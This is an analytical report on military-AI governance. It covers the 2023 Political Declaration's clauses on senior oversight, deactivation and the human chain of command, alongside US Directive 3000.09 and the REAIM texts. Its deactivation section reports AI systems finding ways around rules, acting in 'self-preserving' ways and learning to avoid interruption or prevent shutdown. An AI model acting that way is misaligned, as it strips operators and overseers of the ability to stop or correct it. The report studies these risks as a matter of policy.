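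A week after Trump signed it, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack so that the host country would expel American forces or close its airspace to them. He asked about friendly fire, foreign manipulation, civilian harm and what allies have been told, but did not directly ask whether the same officials will still have to approve autonomous weapons.

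Congress could protect the approvals by writing them into law, which a president could not repeal by memorandum. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included such a provision in its draft of the annual defence policy bill. The provision would codify the existing review process and set criteria for testing. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which reviewers could consult when assessing similar weapons. The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

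It was unclear whether the provision would become law. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* says the House narrowly passed its version of the bill in July, while Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's in protest over the war with Iran. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes negotiators working on a final text, and a committee's draft can change a great deal at that stage.

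If the Autonomous Warfare Command bought its own drones, a revised Directive 3000.09 would also need to make clear who had to submit them for review by senior officials. Vincent reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 2027 and plans to discuss with Congress giving it powers to buy equipment, like those of the armed services. The directive already applies to all combatant commands, so the new command would have to follow it. But the directive also lists the leaders who must submit weapons for review, and the head of Special Operations Command is the only combatant commander on that list.

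### Oversight of other AI projects

Most military AI has to rely on oversight other than the senior reviews. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a study of some of these arrangements. The GAO surveyed ten officials about ten of more than 300 projects that use AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The projects included systems that identify targets, process surveillance and help commanders make tactical decisions.

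The investigators compared the projects with six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo, including oversight across the department, testing and real-time monitoring. Most project teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.

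These answers show that some officials developing military AI could not say whether basic supervision would continue once the system was in service. A deputy minister or general who relied on these teams for information could easily miss a problem. The answers do not show how most Pentagon projects perform, because ten is a small share of 300, the officials were describing their own work, and some of the projects were at an early stage. They also do not show that the senior reviews failed, since the survey concerned a different set of guidelines.

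The guidelines also carry less authority than the directive. Alissa Czyz, who led the GAO's work, told KJZZ that the memo was "not a department instruction", although the Pentagon had signalled that its staff should follow it. The division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of those posts were filled in February 2026. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the shortage and clarify the duties and meeting schedule of the office that oversees responsible AI.

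Senior officials who approve autonomous weapons also depend on specialists. They cannot test a drone themselves, so their fielding decisions can be no better than the evidence they receive. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds. The same three officials could still sign the approvals after such a cut, but they might know less about the weapons.

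### How different procedures can satisfy Paragraph C

Paragraph C does not require other endorsing states to copy the American reviews. Suppose three governments buy the same target-recognition software for their artillery. In one country, the defence minister must approve the software before development and again before the army receives it. In another, the chief of staff receives regular reports and can order changes, but the procurement office decides whether to buy. In the third, a committee of deputy ministers sorts projects by risk and closely follows only the most dangerous, including this one.

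Each of these governments could reasonably claim to follow Paragraph C, because its senior people know about the project and can influence its development and fielding. But only the minister in the first country clearly has the power to keep the software out of service. A fourth government, whose minister only signed a defence budget that included the software, would have a much weaker claim.

Britain and Japan have both endorsed the Declaration and published their own military AI rules. Britain's JSP 936, a defence ministry directive, provides for "responsible AI senior officers", and Japan issued guidelines on AI in defence equipment in 2025. A title such as "senior officer" does not establish whether its holder can stop a project or only advise the person who can.

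The United States, too, has senior oversight that does not depend on a veto. The policy chief's general oversight under the Department of Defense's directive covers semi-autonomous weapons and others exempt from senior review. The department's chief AI officer monitors the AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and advises the Secretary of Defense. The United States can cite these duties in response to the objection that most of its AI-equipped weapons never undergo senior review, at least if the officials take an active interest in particular projects.

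The same duties would matter if a revised directive abolished the senior approvals. That might leave no official below the Secretary and Deputy Secretary with a clear right to forbid an autonomous weapon, which would greatly change who holds power at the Pentagon. But the United States could still say that it followed Paragraph C, as long as senior officials continued to oversee the development and fielding of such weapons.

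## The deactivation clause and what sets it off

Paragraph J of the 2023 Declaration concerns systems that go wrong in service, when the officials who approved them have little direct control over them. It recommends that states adopt "appropriate safeguards to mitigate risks of failures" in military AI, and gives deactivation only as an example. A state could therefore follow Paragraph J while fielding a system that nobody can switch off, if its other safeguards were good enough.

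The mechanism begins when a deployed system shows "unintended behavior", which a person or another machine detects and a response follows. Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat should follow a smuggler's vessel at a distance but starts to steer straight at it. A sailor watching a screen might notice, or a separate program might compare the boat's position with the permitted distance. Either could then disengage the boat by breaking off the pursuit, or deactivate it by cutting the engine. The Declaration does not define "disengage" or "deactivate", and it allows other responses, such as slowing the boat down.

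Detecting a problem may be harder than switching the system off, and an off switch is of little use if nobody knows when to press it. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) pointed out that a machine would need to be aware of itself and its surroundings to diagnose its own faults, which was beyond the AI of the time. Unintended consequences are also difficult to predict by definition.

Paragraph J covers more systems than the senior-official clause because it is not limited to high-consequence applications. Steene and Jenks write that it applies to "any and all military AI capabilities", including those unrelated to an attack. They add that safeguards can apply during design and development as well as during operations.

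### From an off switch to "appropriate safeguards"

The wording goes back to the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the Pentagon and was then led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The Pentagon asked the Board in 2018 to propose ethical principles for AI. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) reports that the request followed a revolt at Google, where some 4,000 employees had signed a petition against the company's work on software for identifying suspected militants.

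The Defense Innovation Board called one of its five principles "governable". Under the original wording, military AI would have the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended escalatory or other behavior". Some members thought this left too much to chance, Klare reports, so the Board changed the phrase to "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". Danny Hillis, a technology entrepreneur on the Board, felt strongly that the word "human" should appear. The members approved the principles unanimously on 31 October 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019), and the amended phrase appears in the Board's *AI Principles*.

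The Pentagon adopted its own version in February 2020. The "governable" principle in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* calls for AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The Pentagon dropped the words "human or automated", so the principle no longer specified who or what would switch systems off.

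The Pentagon also cut "escalatory or other". The principle still covers every kind of unintended behaviour, but the cut removed the only reference to escalation. According to Klare, arms control specialists particularly worry that AI could make a crisis worse, perhaps a nuclear one, against commanders' wishes.

The Pentagon's version still required the ability to deactivate a system. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a system, according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*. The Pentagon repeated the principle word for word when it revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023.

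NATO's AI strategy of 2021 was the first text to give deactivation as only an example of the steps that could be taken. An article from NATO (2020) had linked governability to a technical ability to "disengage or deactivate in case of unintended behaviour". In the strategy, NATO members agreed that their AI would allow for "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems", so they still committed themselves to having some way to act. NATO's later revision of the strategy again lists governability among the alliance's principles.

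The American draft of February 2023 returned to the Pentagon's firmer wording. States should "design and engineer military AI capabilities so that they possess" the ability to disengage or deactivate misbehaving systems, according to the reprint in Inside Unmanned Systems. The draft separately recommended "other appropriate safeguards" against serious failures, and states could borrow these safeguards from ordinary military equipment or civilian AI.

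The final text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* merges the two recommendations in Paragraph J. States should now adopt appropriate safeguards, which may include ways to notice and prevent unintended consequences and an ability to respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". Deactivation is an example of a response, and the ability to respond is an example of a safeguard. Paragraph J is therefore looser than NATO's principle, which requires allies to be able to take some step but lets them choose which one.

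The drafters also removed "design and engineer" from this recommendation. The phrase remains in Paragraph H, which recommends that engineers build military AI to fulfil its intended functions, but no longer applies to the means of stopping a system. The final text is broader than the draft in one respect, because Paragraph J covers failures of any size, while the "other" safeguards in the draft were for "serious failures".

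Steene and Jenks do not explain why the clause changed. They trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's principles and note its similarity to NATO's, but they name no source for Paragraph J. It very likely has the same origin, given the shared phrases. The State Department's summary still describes high-consequence applications as "capable of being deactivated", which fits the draft better than the final text.

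### Reasons for and against the looser wording

Armed forces already use many weapons that they cannot turn off or recall after a certain point, such as artillery shells once fired and some missiles in the last part of their flight. In the supporting document to its *AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board considered whether the Pentagon should build AI systems that it could disable completely. It warned that "setting a higher bar for AI systems could constrain the Department", because the military has weapons without AI that have the same limit. A missile that used AI to recognise its target in the final seconds might have fallen short of the February draft's standard, even if it was more accurate than an older missile without AI.

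Communications are another difficulty. An operator can stop a distant drone only while a signal reaches it, and an enemy will try to jam that signal. If the drone shut down whenever it lost contact, the enemy could easily defeat it by jamming. Shutting down would also make some missions impossible, including those that armies want autonomous drones for.

Switching off may be the wrong response for software that is not a weapon. If a missile-warning program starts to raise false alarms, its users may be safer with a degraded system than with none, at least until a backup is running. Milo Medin, a Google vice president on the Board, also told reporters that military cyber operations would raise complex questions, because it is hard to limit the scope of software in linked systems, where the consequences are not easy to understand (Federal News Network, *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’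 to keep rogue AI in check*). Shutting down one program could disrupt others that depend on it.

Steene and Jenks give an example of a machine that is a better safeguard than a person. Some space-launch vehicles carry AI-enabled systems that monitor the flight and destroy the rocket if something goes wrong. These systems react much faster than a person watching the flight and starting the self-destruct sequence by hand, so they provide a greater safety margin.

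The rocket example is a good argument for automatic safeguards, but not for loosening the clause. The Pentagon's principle and the February draft both called for an ability to deactivate systems, but neither required a human to do it. Destroying a rocket also deactivates it, so the example would have met the stricter standard.

The main argument against the looser wording is that an off switch can deal with faults nobody foresaw. Testing, training and limits on where a system may go work best against problems engineers have anticipated. Hillis told the Board that AI systems he had built found "very tricky ways around the rules". Their behaviour was sometimes "kind of self-preserving", which he considered one of their most dangerous potential aspects. If he was right, states most need a reliable way to stop AI when their other precautions have failed.

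The looser wording also makes it easier for a state to field AI without any means of deactivation. Doing so would plainly have departed from the draft's recommendation, but under Paragraph J the state can answer that its tests and operator training were appropriate safeguards. Removing "design and engineer" makes this worse, because engineers can usually build in a means of stopping a system more easily than they can add one later.

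The drafters could have dealt with the difficult cases more narrowly by keeping the ability to deactivate as the rule and making an exception for systems that nobody can practicably stop, or by allowing a safe fallback in place of a shutdown. The Board knew about weapons that no one can recall, yet it made deactivation part of its principle, partly because it thought fears of AI learning to disobey commands were "not unreasonable".

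Steene and Jenks restore some of the clause's force by reading "appropriate" as a scale, with stricter safeguards for graver possible failures. A program that schedules vehicle maintenance might need only a clerk who can ignore its advice. That standard would be hard to defend for a drone that can spend hours looking for people to attack. On this reading, a state would need a strong reason to field such a drone without a means of stopping it. But the state still makes that judgement, and the scale appears in the commentary, not in Paragraph J.

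### Whose intention counts

Paragraph J does not specify whose intention the system has to depart from before its behaviour is "unintended". Hillis spoke of behaviour out of line with "the intent and goals of the designer". Paragraph H gives this view some support by referring to the functions a system's designers intended it to fulfil. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 instead defines an "unintended engagement" as an attack on people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets".

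The choice matters when designers and commanders want different things. Suppose engineers design a program to recommend artillery targets only with at least 95 per cent confidence, and a commander lowers the threshold to 60 per cent. The program then recommends many more targets, as the commander intended but the designers did not. A cautious state could treat a departure from either the designers' or the commander's intention as a reason to respond. Paragraph J permits that policy but does not require it.

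Steene and Jenks point out that lawful conduct may have unintended consequences, so a state should not wait for a violation of the law of war before it acts. Conversely, if a commander orders an unlawful attack and the system carries it out as designed, nothing unintended has happened, so Paragraph J offers little protection against misuse by the person in control. Paragraph B and the law of war would still apply.

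A system can also behave as intended and still have unwanted effects. An autonomous aircraft might patrol the correct route but alarm a neighbouring state, which puts its own forces on alert. Paragraph J recommends an ability to detect and avoid "unintended consequences", which would cover the alert. But it recommends an ability to respond only when a system shows "unintended behavior". The aircraft has not done so, though its commander could still recall it.

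### Who holds the switch

Paragraph J makes states responsible for adopting safeguards but does not specify who operates them. The power to deactivate a system could belong to its operator, a commander or a defence minister. A state that buys its drones abroad might even accept a design that lets the manufacturer shut them down. Paragraph J does not exclude this, although it could expose the buyer to pressure from another country.

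Michael McQuade, another Board member, told reporters that the Board's wording was neutral on whether a person, ordinary software or another AI system should control the off switch. Medin suggested that simple software with predictable rules could watch over a more intelligent but less predictable AI. Engineers could also make some actions physically impossible. Breaking Defense compared this to the gear in old fighter planes that stopped a machine gun from firing when a propeller blade was in the way.

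If a separate program shuts down a drone, whoever wrote its rules decided in advance when the mission should end, and the operator may be unable to overrule it, even for a good reason. If only the operator can shut down the drone, the decision stays with someone who can consider the circumstances but may be too slow. The Board's phrase "human or automated" at least made this choice explicit. The Declaration leaves it to each state, as did the February draft.

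The United States has partly answered the question of who deactivates a system in Directive 3000.09, which requires that trained operators have a clear way to switch functions off. Another government could adopt the same rule, but Paragraph J does not mention operators.

Paragraph C does not give senior officials the power to deactivate a system either. Officials who oversee the development of a high-consequence system should presumably ask whether engineers can stop it and who would give the order, but they could oversee it properly without being able to turn it off themselves.

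### When an operator or a system does not stop

Paragraph J recommends that states have the ability to respond, but it does not oblige them to use it. Suppose a naval gun that shoots down missiles also starts to track a seabird, and its operator leaves it running during an attack because he or she judges that deactivating it would be more dangerous. The state has still followed Paragraph J, because the operator was able to deactivate the gun. If the operator had disobeyed an order to switch it off, national military law would deal with the disobedience.

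If a system reliably prevents its own shutdown, a state cannot claim the ability to deactivate it. But since deactivation is only an example of a safeguard, the state could still point to others, such as a limited supply of fuel.

The Defense Innovation Board took the possibility of resistance seriously and discussed reinforcement learning, in which software learns through trial and error to earn a numerical reward. If interruptions reduce that reward, the software may learn to avoid them. The Board cited research on "safe interruptibility" in which such software learned to behave optimally despite operators' interruptions. It acknowledged that interrupting a system without spoiling what it continues to learn is "no easy task". The research offered a possible approach but did not establish that engineers could guarantee a complex weapon would respond to operators' interruptions.

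Paragraph I of the Declaration recommends that states ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded" in systems that continue to learn. A working off switch is surely such a feature in any system that has one. A state that found its drones were becoming harder to stop would have difficulty reconciling this with Paragraph I, even if it had other safeguards under Paragraph J.

However, drones should reject a shutdown command if an enemy has faked it. Directive 3000.09 requires protection against interference by "unauthorized parties" for this sort of reason. The Declaration does not similarly distinguish genuine orders to stop from false ones, so engineers have to decide how a system will tell them apart.

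### Loitering munitions without a data link

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target, then crashes into it. Suppose an army launches eight of them to hunt for enemy air-defence radars. They can stay in the air for an hour, and an operator can cancel any attack through a data link. After twenty minutes the enemy jams the link, so the munitions can no longer send pictures to the operator or receive commands.

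If the designers programmed the munitions to continue the search without a link, continuing it is not unintended behaviour. But if one of the munitions leaves the search area and heads for the radar of a civilian airport, neither the designers nor the commander intended that behaviour.

In 2019 the Arms Control Association asked the Board for a rule that, according to Klare, would have required autonomous systems to deactivate automatically as soon as they lost contact with their operators. None of the later texts included that rule.

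| Text | The link fails, but the search goes as planned | One munition heads for the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Control Association's request, 2019 | All eight deactivate automatically | The munition has already deactivated |
| Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | No deactivation required | A human or automated means of stopping it must exist |
| Pentagon principle, 2020 | No deactivation required | A means of stopping it must exist |
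| NATO, 2021 | No deactivation required | A means of taking some step must exist, such as deactivation |
| February 2023 draft | No deactivation required | A means of stopping it should exist, along with other safeguards against serious failures |
| Final text, November 2023 | No deactivation required | Appropriate safeguards should exist, which may or may not include deactivation |

When the link is down, the operator cannot stop the munition from the console. To make deactivation possible, as the Board, the Pentagon and the February draft envisaged, engineers would have to build the safeguard into the munition. It might check its position against a map and abandon any attack outside the search area. Under NATO's principle, it might instead climb away and wait for the link to return. Under the final text, a state could argue that it did not need an onboard shutdown because it had tested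 the munitions thoroughly and sent them to an area with few civilians.

That argument would be more convincing for a ten-minute flight over open desert than for an hour near a city. If the state accepted Steene and Jenks's scale, the danger to the airport would require a strict safeguard. Testing alone would probably not be enough when engineers could add a simple geographical limit.

Directive 3000.09 is stricter than Paragraph J in this case. Its definition of a failure includes jamming and degraded communications, and its rule on attacks that exceed the intended time and area would apply to the stray munition. Since the munition cannot reach its operator for more input, it would have to break off its attack. The other seven could continue if they stayed within their limits, because the directive does not require every weapon to stop when a link is lost.

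Deactivation also needs care, because a munition that simply cut its motor could fall on a house with its warhead still live. A safer design might disarm the warhead first and then steer the munition to an empty field. If the eight munitions share information, the stray one could also send the others bad data. The Board recommended that engineers design complex systems to isolate a fault or fail gracefully, which here might mean cutting the stray munition's link to the others before it comes down.

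Someone must decide before launch how the munitions will respond to losing their link, because nobody can send them new instructions afterwards. The manufacturer might set the response at the factory, or the commander might choose it for each mission. Paragraph J is compatible with both, but only the second gives the commander any say in when the attack will stop.

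## The human chain of command and the people who order use

A commander who launches a loitering munition is using a fielded system, and the 2023 Declaration gives senior officials no special role in the decision to launch. The three relevant passages are a phrase about the chain of command in the introduction, Paragraph E on care and Paragraph G on training, but none of them specifies who may give the order.

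### A phrase in the introduction

According to the introduction to the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, military use of AI "needs to be accountable", including by being kept "within a responsible human chain of command and control" during military operations. The February draft already contained the phrase about the chain of command.

A few arrangements would be hard to reconcile with these words. If an army let a manufacturer's engineers launch its armed drones on their own initiative, the people using the drones would be outside the chain. If a planning program sent orders straight to units without an officer adopting them, one link in the chain would be a machine. But the phrase sets no minimum rank for any kind of weapon, so any human superior in the chain, from a head of government to a sergeant, may order an attack.

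The words "during military operations" limit the phrase further. A civilian personnel office can run recruiting software without a general in charge. A civilian intelligence agency that flies armed drones is also outside the military chain of command, and its government could argue that the Declaration does not cover those drones because it concerns military AI.

The phrase "human chain of command" almost certainly comes from the talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Governments agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018, including one on command, and added an eleventh in 2019. The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019) records the decision to endorse all eleven. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, reprints them in full.

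| | Guiding principle (d), 2019 | Introduction to the 2023 Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | "any emerging weapons system" within the CCW's scope | "military AI capabilities" |
| Activities | Developing, deploying and using | Use |
| Standard | Accountability "must be ensured in accordance with applicable international law" | Use "needs to be accountable" |
| Command | "a responsible chain of human command and control" | "a responsible human chain of command and control" |

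Steene and Jenks do not explain where the Declaration's phrase came from, but the two versions are so similar that coincidence is unlikely. The older version also had an advantage for anyone seeking endorsements, because the idea had already passed at the 2019 meeting, where the participants included China, Russia, India, Israel and the United States, governments with very different views on autonomous weapons.

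The US-drafted Declaration extends the idea from weapons to all military AI but narrows it to use. It does not adopt guiding principle (b), under which "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". Neither that principle nor the Declaration's introduction names a decision-maker, but the principle refers directly to decisions on use, while the introduction refers only to the structure in which use takes place.

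### Responsible command in the law of war

"Responsible" can mean sensible, as in "responsible AI", but in international humanitarian law a responsible command is one that answers for its subordinates. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines a party's armed forces as the organised forces, groups and units "under a command responsible to that Party for the conduct of its subordinates". The article also requires these forces to have an internal disciplinary system that enforces international humanitarian law.

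Article 43 requires a line of authority from the soldier to the state, but domestic law decides who holds each position in it. One constitution may give the final decision on an air strike to a president, another to a cabinet, and a third to the chief of staff. If a parliament moved that power from the chief of staff to the defence minister, the army would still have a responsible command. Article 43 applies even if the enemy does not recognise the government that the army serves, so the rule does not depend on how that government came to power.

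Command responsibility is a related rule about when superiors are guilty of their subordinates' crimes. In a statement to the CCW talks, Human Rights Watch (2019) said that commanders are responsible if they knew or should have known that a subordinate's actions would be unlawful and did not prevent or punish them. An artillery commander who learns that a crew plans to shell a hospital must stop the crew, and if she learns only afterwards, she must see that the crew faces punishment.

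The rule fits autonomous weapons poorly because a drone cannot commit a crime or be punished. If a drone attacks an ambulance that nobody chose as a target, there may be no guilty subordinate whose crime the commander could answer for. She could still be guilty for her own order, for example if she knew the drone could not tell ambulances from army trucks and sent it to a road full of both. But if she had good reason to trust the drone, it may be impossible to convict anyone. Human Rights Watch concluded that fully autonomous weapons would create a gap in individual criminal responsibility for war crimes.

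Richard Moyes wrote the *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019) for Article 36, a British group that campaigns for scrutiny of weapons. He does not support autonomous weapons, but he sees some use in guiding principle (d) because it implies that gaps in accountability come from how people organise and manage their forces, not from the technology itself. If that is right, a state can close the gap by deciding in advance who answers for a drone's attacks. Having a chain of command is not enough, since every regular army already has one.

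### Care and training

Paragraph E recommends that states ensure "relevant personnel exercise appropriate care" in developing, deploying and using military AI. Steene and Jenks explain that the word "relevant" is included because different people do these jobs. They write that, for people who use AI in armed conflict, appropriate care would include following the law of war. A drone operator who ignored a warning that civilians had entered the area would presumably fall short of that, as would a commander who told the operator to ignore it. Paragraph E covers how these people do their jobs but leaves the state to decide which of them may order the attack.

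Paragraph G is the only measure that mentions approving the use of military AI. Under this paragraph, states should train the people who "use or approve the use of" these systems to understand the systems' capabilities and limitations well enough to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" on their use. Steene and Jenks identify these people as "operators and/or commanders".

The training should also reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations without thinking. The February draft did not mention it, and Depp sees the addition as a sign of greater attention to how people and machines work together.

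Paragraph G does not recommend requiring anyone's approval. Two armies might use the same program to recommend mortar targets. In the first, a company commander must ask battalion headquarters before firing at a target the program has found, while in the second the company commander may fire at once. Both armies follow Paragraph G if everyone involved, including the battalion staff in the first army, has been trained to understand the program's limitations, for example that it sometimes mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles at dusk.

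Good training also cannot make up for a lack of time. A well-trained officer may know why a recommendation is doubtful but have only a few seconds to accept or reject it. The training in Paragraph G is meant to enable people to make judgements about use. A state that trained its officers well but gave them no realistic chance to apply that training would follow the paragraph's wording but defeat its purpose.

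### The missing reference to human judgment

The February draft, as reprinted in Inside Unmanned Systems, included "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the care that personnel should exercise. The drafters cut those words before November. The United States kept the same standard in its own Directive 3000.09.

Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that most governments in the CCW talks spoke of "human control", while the United States argued that "human judgment" was more meaningful. In 2019 the American delegation insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the group's final report, and Brazil and other delegations criticised the decision. Austria, Brazil and Mexico wanted people to be directly involved in decisions to use force, for ethical as well as legal reasons.

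"Human judgment" is a looser standard than it may sound. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States told the CCW group that the directive's standard reflected "a deliberate decision to permit weapons that are programmed to make 'decisions'" about targeting. A commander could exercise judgment by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, and let software choose the individual targets.

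Neither Depp nor Steene and Jenks explain why the phrase disappeared from the Declaration. Most plausibly, governments that preferred "human control" did not want to endorse the American alternative. Austria, for instance, later helped lead the Declaration's working group on oversight. The drafters may also have thought the phrase unsuitable for a measure that covers payroll software, or unnecessary because Paragraph G already mentions judgments on use. These reasons are compatible, but there is no direct evidence for any of them.

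Cutting "appropriate levels of human judgment" probably changed little about what the United States had to do, given how its officials understood the phrase. It mattered more for everyone else. A parliament or campaign group could have quoted the phrase against a government that left too much to its weapons, and argued about what was appropriate. Now it would have to base the same argument on "appropriate care" and the purpose of a training measure.

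### The nuclear sentence

The drafters also removed a sentence recommending that states keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" would include the work of analysts who judge whether a missile warning is real, and "executing" would include the work of the crews who launch the weapons. The United States, France and Britain had already made this commitment in the same words in a 2022 working paper on nuclear weapons.

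When American officials released the draft, a senior State Department official described the sentence to reporters as a key aspect of the Declaration, according to Defense One (2023). Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary responsible for arms control, wanted even countries without nuclear weapons to adopt it. "The more countries we can have adopt them, the better," she said of such norms in remarks published by VOA.

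Her argument met the fear of legitimising nuclear weapons that Depp describes, because a government that wants to abolish these weapons might hesitate to endorse a text on the proper way to decide to use them. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, give a more diplomatic reason. Citing remarks Jenkins made in November 2023, they write that American consultations with allies had shown the subject needed "much more discussion". Both accounts could be true, since a diplomat might describe a strong objection in those terms.

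The evidence is against the more suspicious explanation, that Washington wanted to keep open the option of automating nuclear decisions. The commitment with France and Britain remained in place, and in November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The sentence also returned in the REAIM Blueprint of 2024. Depp did not expect its removal from the Declaration to have much effect on American policy, because the 2022 US nuclear policy review contained a similar commitment. He still considered it a serious loss, and urged Washington to seek agreement among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and with India, Pakistan and Israel.

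The nuclear sentence was the only measure in the draft that reserved a particular decision for humans. Without it, a nuclear-armed state could change its policy on human control without departing from any specific measure in the Declaration, although the phrase about a human chain of command would still count against letting a machine make that decision.

But even the deleted sentence did not specify which human should decide. It referred to "sovereign decisions", so each state could give the power to a president, a prime minister or a committee. Russia was slightly more specific in its report to a 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, claiming "strict oversight at the level of the country's highest military and political leadership" (unofficial translation in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*). That wording leaves open whether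 oversight includes the power to order or forbid a launch.

### When AI starts the attack

The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor it. A state can make this large change to the human role in attacks while keeping the same chain of command.

The report of this change is credible, but outsiders cannot check the details because the text is unpublished. Bloomberg's journalists read it, and a Joint Staff spokesperson confirmed in their article, carried by NDTV, that the revision was "significant" and included a new chapter covering AI. The passage comes from a chapter on the future of targeting, so it describes what the military expects and does not instruct anyone to hand over attacks to AI now. The same doctrine warns that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous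 systems".

Suppose a commander orders forty armed drones to patrol a strait for six hours and attack any missile boats they find. Today, a controller might examine each boat and start each attack. In a future system, the software would start the attacks while the controller watched. The commander's initial order would then be the only order a person gave.

This change would be compatible with the Declaration. A human commander would have ordered the mission and would answer to a superior for it. The commander could show appropriate care by choosing a strait without fishing boats, and both the commander and the controller could be very well trained. The doctrine also addresses some of the Declaration's concerns by warning against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It holds commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area.

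The best counter-argument rests on the "context-informed judgments" in Paragraph G. If each attack counts as a separate use of the drones, someone should know the circumstances of each attack and make a judgment about it. A controller watching forty drones at once may not be able to do that. But the judgments in Paragraph G are on "the use of those systems", which more naturally means the decision to employ the drones than the choice of each target. A state could therefore reply that the commander made the necessary judgment before the drones took off.

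The problem with that reply, according to Moyes's commentary on the CCW principles, is that a commander may be accountable for an attack without being "reasonably responsible" for it, because the institution has authorised a system with too much freedom to act. If one of the forty drones sinks a ferry, the navy can name the officer who ordered the patrol. But that officer may have had no practical way to prevent the attack, and the people who decided that one controller could monitor forty drones may not be in the operational chain of command. Moyes fears that responsibility could be spread so widely that it no longer falls on anyone.

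The doctrine says that relying exclusively on AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not supply those guidelines.

### A new command for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon may also change the chain of command. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 in a speech at Marine Corps Base Quantico. A four-star officer will lead it, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). The United States has eleven combatant commands and last created one in 2019, for space. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will also set up a component command.

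The command does not exist yet. A team called Project Agincourt is planning it under Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader who reports directly to Hegseth. According to the internal memo that Vincent obtained, the Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command. But West and his deputy wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so Hegseth may be able to create part of the organisation without congressional approval.

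Neither the announcement nor the memo specifies who would order the command's drones into action. The memo gives the command the mission of building and sustaining uncrewed forces, which suggests it would supply them to others, but also of delivering "persistent combat power", which suggests it might fight. The command could follow the model of US Special Operations Command, which trains its own forces and buys some of their equipment, while the regional commander normally directs them on operations. In that case, an admiral in the Pacific would still order drone attacks there. Alternatively, the President could assign missions directly to the new commander, and a single officer might then direct autonomous attacks in several regions at once.

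That choice would matter a great deal to the admiral, and perhaps to allies who host American forces and are used to dealing with the regional commander. But they could not use the Declaration to object to either arrangement, because in both cases a human officer would order the use of the drones and answer to the Secretary of Defense and the President.

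## What the three REAIM texts say about oversight and command

None of the three REAIM texts mentions senior officials or deactivation. Their passages on authority mostly concern human responsibility in general, and only the Pathways to Action of 2026 includes recommendations about the chain of command. The table compares the three texts with the final text of the 2023 Declaration, which Steene and Jenks reproduce in their commentary. Bracketed numbers refer to points in the REAIM texts.

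| Feature | 2023 Declaration | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint, 2024 | Pathways, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officials | Should oversee development and deployment of high-consequence AI (Paragraph C) | No mention | No mention | No mention, but a "focal point" should help with coordination (21) |
| Deactivation | One example of a response to unintended behaviour (Paragraph J) | No mention, but "appropriate safeguards" (12) | No mention, but safeguards against malfunctions (9d) | No mention |
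| Chain of command | "Responsible human chain of command and control" (introduction) | No mention | No mention as a safeguard | Clear chains (20) and training for the people in them (13) |
| Human judgement | Training should enable "context-informed judgments" (Paragraph G) | No mention, but human oversight of use (12) | Measures on judgement and control over force (9e) | Decision-support AI should not replace it (12) |
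| Nuclear decisions | No mention | No mention | Human control and involvement (5) | No mention |

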